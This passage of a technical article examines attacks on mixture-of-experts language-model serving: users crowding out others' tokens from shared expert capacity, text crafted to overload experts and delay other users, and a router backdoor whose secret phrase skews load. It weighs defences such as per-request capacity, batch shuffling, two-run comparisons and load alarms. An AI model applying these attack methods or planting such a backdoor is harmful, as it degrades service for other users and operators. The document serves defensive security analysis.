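More generally, Yona and colleagues advise keeping different users' data independent within a batch. One way to do this is to apply the capacity limit to each request separately. With eight experts, k = 2 and C = 1.6, a request of 12 tokens would get 4.8 places at each expert, which rounds to five. In the denial-of-expert test, six of the target's tokens were routed to the same expert, so one of them would not get a place. But this would happen in every batch, and other users' tokens could not take the remaining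 five places.

The same formula fails during generation. A request that contributes one token would get 0.4 places per expert, which rounds to zero, so the code must guarantee at least one. One place is always enough for one token, but eight requests would then reserve 64 places for 16 assignments, as much padding as a whole-batch capacity needs.

Operators can also put different users in separate batches, which requires changing the scheduler but not the model. This loses much of the benefit of pooling requests, so it suits customers with enough traffic to fill their own batches, or requests sensitive enough to justify the loss.

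Developers who train their own models can also give each expert a fixed score threshold. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, estimating the thresholds during training from the scores of many batches. A token goes to every expert whose threshold its score exceeds, regardless of the other tokens in the batch. Their 2.4-billion-parameter model had a lower prediction loss than one with top-k routing (2.620 against 2.687). A model trained with expert choice routing over large batches can also switch to such thresholds for serving without retraining.

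The drawback is that the number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch. Sun and colleagues set an expert capacity in their experiments to keep the processors from running out of memory. If a server applied such a limit across users, their tokens would again compete for space.

### Shuffling the batch

Hayes and colleagues list several weaker measures for operators who want to keep a shared limit: random batch order, a larger capacity factor, and sampling experts instead of always taking the top k. They report that their random search failed against each one, but they did not test an attacker who knows about the measure and adapts to it. This omission matters most for random batch order. The same text can produce a different result on each attempt, so a search that tries each text only once is unreliable. An attacker could instead try each text several times and average the results.

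The following simple calculation is only an illustration of how much protection random order gives. Suppose the batch is the one from the main experiment, with eight requests of 12 tokens and a capacity of 38, and the attacker and the target compete for an expert that is their tokens' first choice.

If the attacker has exactly 38 tokens for this expert, spread over all seven requests, the target loses every place only when it comes last, which happens in one order in eight. In any other position, at least one attacker request comes after it, which leaves at least one place free. If all 84 of the attacker's tokens go to the expert, the target loses every place whenever at least four requests come before it, because four requests contain 48 tokens. This happens in half of all orders.

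For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with different orders and investigating if the outputs differ significantly. The table assumes two independent random orders.

| Outcome | Attacker only just fills the expert | All attacker tokens go to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Target fully blocked in a single run | 12.5% | 50% |
| Blocked in neither of two runs | 76.6% | 25% |
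| Blocked in exactly one of two runs | 21.9% | 50% |
| Blocked in both runs | 1.6% | 25% |
| Blocked at least once in ten single-run batches | 73.7% | 99.9% |

The comparison can reveal an attack only when a request is blocked in one run but not the other. The operator would get 14 such warnings for every request blocked in both runs against the weaker attacker, but only two against the stronger one. Reversing the first order for the second run works better. A target with four or more attacker requests ahead of it in the first run then has at most three ahead of it in the second, so in this example it can't lose every place in both runs.

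Running the model twice doubles the computation for the request. Rounding can also make the two outputs differ, so the operator needs either batch-invariant kernels or a tolerance for small differences. If the lost expert barely affects the answer, the outputs will match despite the attack.

The last row of the table shows why repeated attempts matter. Shuffling lowers the chance of success in one batch, but an attacker willing to disturb any request of a certain kind can keep sending the same text. Limiting one customer's share of the batch helps because three requests are too few to fill the expert on their own.

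### More room and less predictable experts

Below C = n/k, a larger capacity factor makes overflow harder but not impossible. It also helps against a backdoor that Zou and colleagues built into image classifiers and designed to activate when experts overflow. On one image benchmark, their two models produced the attacker's chosen label for 87.0% and 83.6% of trigger images at C = 0.3, but for under 5% at C = 1.05. The code dropped the highest-scoring tokens first in both cases. Operators should therefore choose their own capacity factor rather than accept one from the model's publisher.

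Sampling addresses a different weakness, the predictability of top-k selection, which lets an attacker work out which experts to fill. If the router instead draws k experts at random, in proportion to their gate scores, the attacker has to guess. Hayes and colleagues don't report how this affects answer quality.

Later work on sampling, done for other reasons, suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on which choices the server makes at random. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes tests on Granite-MoE-3B with random selection in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell significantly when that layer was one of the first two, but not when it was a middle or later layer.

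In *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) always kept a token's highest-ranked experts and sampled only the rest. On competition problems that Qwen3-30B could already solve reliably, the pass rate fell by 0.1%. But the highest-ranked experts remain as predictable as before. The method fixes five of the eight experts that Qwen3-30B uses for each token, and the same default rule would fix both of Mixtral's, leaving nothing to sample. Sampling also makes the two-run check harder to interpret, because the outputs may differ for a reason unrelated to the batch.

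### Dropping the lowest scores

Operators also have a reason to bring capacity limits back, because under expert parallelism the other processors must wait for the busiest one. He et al. found experts in the open model OLMoE with more than seven times the average load. Their method, presented at ICLR 2026, limits how many tokens each expert accepts during serving and drops the excess.

One paper compared several rules for choosing which tokens to drop. Dropping by batch order scored lowest of the three rules below, and the paper called it unstable, citing Hayes and colleagues. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, on which OLMoE scored 64.0 with no limit on tokens per expert.

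| Capacity factor C | Later tokens dropped | Random tokens dropped | Lowest gate scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| 1 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 61.1 |

On eight processors, score-based dropping at C = 1.5 made the instruction-tuned Mixtral 1.87 times as fast as without a limit, while its average over nine benchmarks fell only from 74.3 to 73.8. Scores on individual benchmarks can fall further than the average. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite at C = 2, the overall average fell by 1.1 points, but the score on school mathematics fell from 66.4 to 62.7.

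With score-based dropping, a request still depends on the other requests in its batch. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and the target's tokens score 0.6 and 0.5. Another request's token has no effect if it scores 0.4, but if it scores 0.7, it displaces the target's 0.5 token, regardless of the order of the requests in the batch. He and colleagues tested on ordinary benchmarks without hostile users, so their results don't show how hard it is for an attacker's tokens to outscore the target's.

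A variant called Expanded Drop also lets tokens use spare places at other experts on the same processor. It raised Mixtral's average to 74.5, with a speedup of 1.85. However, the number of spare places depends on the other requests, so those requests can change the target's computation even when all of the target's original choices fit.

### What dropless serving costs when routing is skewed

A capacity limit also bounds delay, because at C = 1.5 no expert processes more than 1.5 times the even load. Without a limit, an expert may receive every token in the batch, which is n/k times the even load, or four times in Mixtral. Removing the limit therefore prevents displacement, but skewed routing can then slow everyone in the batch.

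Huang and colleagues measured this with text designed to send most tokens to the same few experts. Their study, published at ICML 2026, gives a formula for the worst case. If a model spreads its experts over D processors with m experts on each, the busiest processor can receive

min(k, m) ÷ (k/D)

times its fair share. For Mixtral on eight processors, with one expert on each, that is 1 ÷ (2/8) = 4. For Qwen3-30B, with 16 experts per processor and k = 8, it is 8. The measured slowdown of the expert computation was smaller, at about 2.7 and 1.9 times. The attacker doesn't know where the experts sit, and the overloaded ones often sit on different processors.

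Users experience the effect as a longer time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Across 13 models on eight processors, this delay rose by 20–148% when batches consisted entirely of attack text. Such batches delay other users only by making them wait in the queue. When half of each batch was ordinary requests, the delay rose by 7–65% for everyone in the batch. The increase was larger with more processors. For Qwen3-30B, it grew in half-attack batches from 12% on eight processors to 53% on 32.

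Huang and colleagues also sent long prompts to commercial services. The attack prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as normal ones to produce a first token, depending on the model. The researchers timed only their own requests, so the test doesn't show how long other customers waited.

Rearranging the experts helps only in some cases. Huang and colleagues identified the experts that attract this kind of text and, in a simulation, placed them on different processors. This reduced their measure of concentration by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 processors. No arrangement helps Llama-4-Scout, which uses only one expert per token, because the processor that holds the overloaded expert always receives all the work.

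Automatic rebalancing reduced concentration less than the purpose-built arrangement did. Some servers move experts every ten minutes or so according to recent traffic. For Qwen3-30B on 32 processors, the concentration score was 0.38 when the balancer had data only from ordinary traffic and 0.33 when it also had data from the attack, compared with 0.25 for the purpose-built arrangement. Moving experts more often adds delay. *FreeBalance* (2026) notes that a server can't decide on a move until the router has assigned tokens to experts, so the whole batch waits while the server transfers the weights.

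Copying a busy expert to several processors can relieve even a single overloaded expert, but the copies take up memory. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a layer of DeepSeek-R1 whose busiest expert received more than 27 times the average load on ordinary text. Adding more than 16 copies per layer brought almost no further improvement. The server uses past traffic to choose which experts to copy, so an attacker whose text overloads a normally quiet expert may benefit because that expert has no copies.

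Filtering out suspicious prompts is also difficult. The attack text is unusually predictable, so a second language model could flag it. Huang and colleagues object that a strict filter would also reject legitimate code. However, they measured a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 1.2 for long attack prompts and 3.8 for code, which leaves some room to set a threshold between them. Their stronger objection is that running the second model on every request adds to the delay that the filter is meant to prevent.

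### A model built to cause delay

The skew can also come from the model itself. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a backdoor called Load Hijack. A malicious publisher changes only the router's weights and releases the model. Ordinary text still spreads across experts as before, but a secret phrase makes the router send over 92% of assignments to a few experts on one processor. On a four-processor Mixtral server, the phrase increased the 99th-percentile time to first token by 43% and cut throughput by 14%.

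This attack requires the publisher to know where the operator will place the experts, so an unexpected arrangement may defeat it. Changing the arrangement does little against the text-based attack.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server counts the assignments each processor receives over 24 prompts and raises an alarm if the busiest receives more than 1.3 times the average. The ratio was 1.04 for normal traffic and 3.78 when every prompt contained the trigger phrase. The alarm also went off when 20% or 30% of prompts contained the phrase, but not at 10%, where the ratio was 1.21.

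After an alarm, the operator takes the model out of service and retrains the router on ordinary text with a penalty for uneven loads. This took 2.8 hours and cut the share of triggered assignments going to the target experts from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly the clean model's level. Quality recovered only partly. Perplexity on ordinary text fell from 12.20 to 11.15, compared with 9.10 for the clean model, so an operator with access to a trusted original would do better to reinstall it.

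The counter should also detect skew caused by a user's text, but retraining is a poor response to that, since the model didn't cause it. Setting a capacity limit for each request is more promising. If each request can send any expert at most C times its even share of tokens, the whole batch stays within the same limit, apart from rounding. An attacker who concentrates tokens on one expert then loses the excess from their own request, and other users' tokens keep their places. The bound is weaker during generation, when every request needs at least one place per expert. None of these studies measured how much quality ordinary requests would lose under such a rule.

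| Fix | Displacement by other users | Delay from skewed routing | Output quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or room for the whole batch | Ends it | No protection | No loss | Delay under skew, and padding with fixed arrays |
| Capacity counted per request | Ends it | Bounded while reading prompts | A request can crowd out its own tokens | Unmeasured loss of quality |
| Separate batches for each user | Ends it between users | Slow batches still hold up the queue | No added loss | Lower throughput |
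| Threshold routing | Ends it if no shared limit remains | Load still varies | Better than top-k in one comparison | Usually a newly trained model |
| Larger C | Harder, but possible below n/k | Looser bound | Improves with C | More padding and waiting |
| Random batch order | Less likely per attempt | No effect | Ordinary overflow continues | Very little |
| Two runs in different orders | Reveals some cases | Adds work | No added loss | Twice the computation |
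| Sampling experts | Harder to aim | Not tested | Can fall, especially from early layers | Answers vary between runs |
| Score-based dropping | Harder, and batch order matters only in ties | Bounded by C | Small average loss at C = 1.5 | Users still compete |
| Moving or copying experts | No effect | Partial relief | No loss | Transfer time or memory |
| Load alarm and router repair | No effect | Catches strong skew | Repair leaves some loss | Hours out of service |
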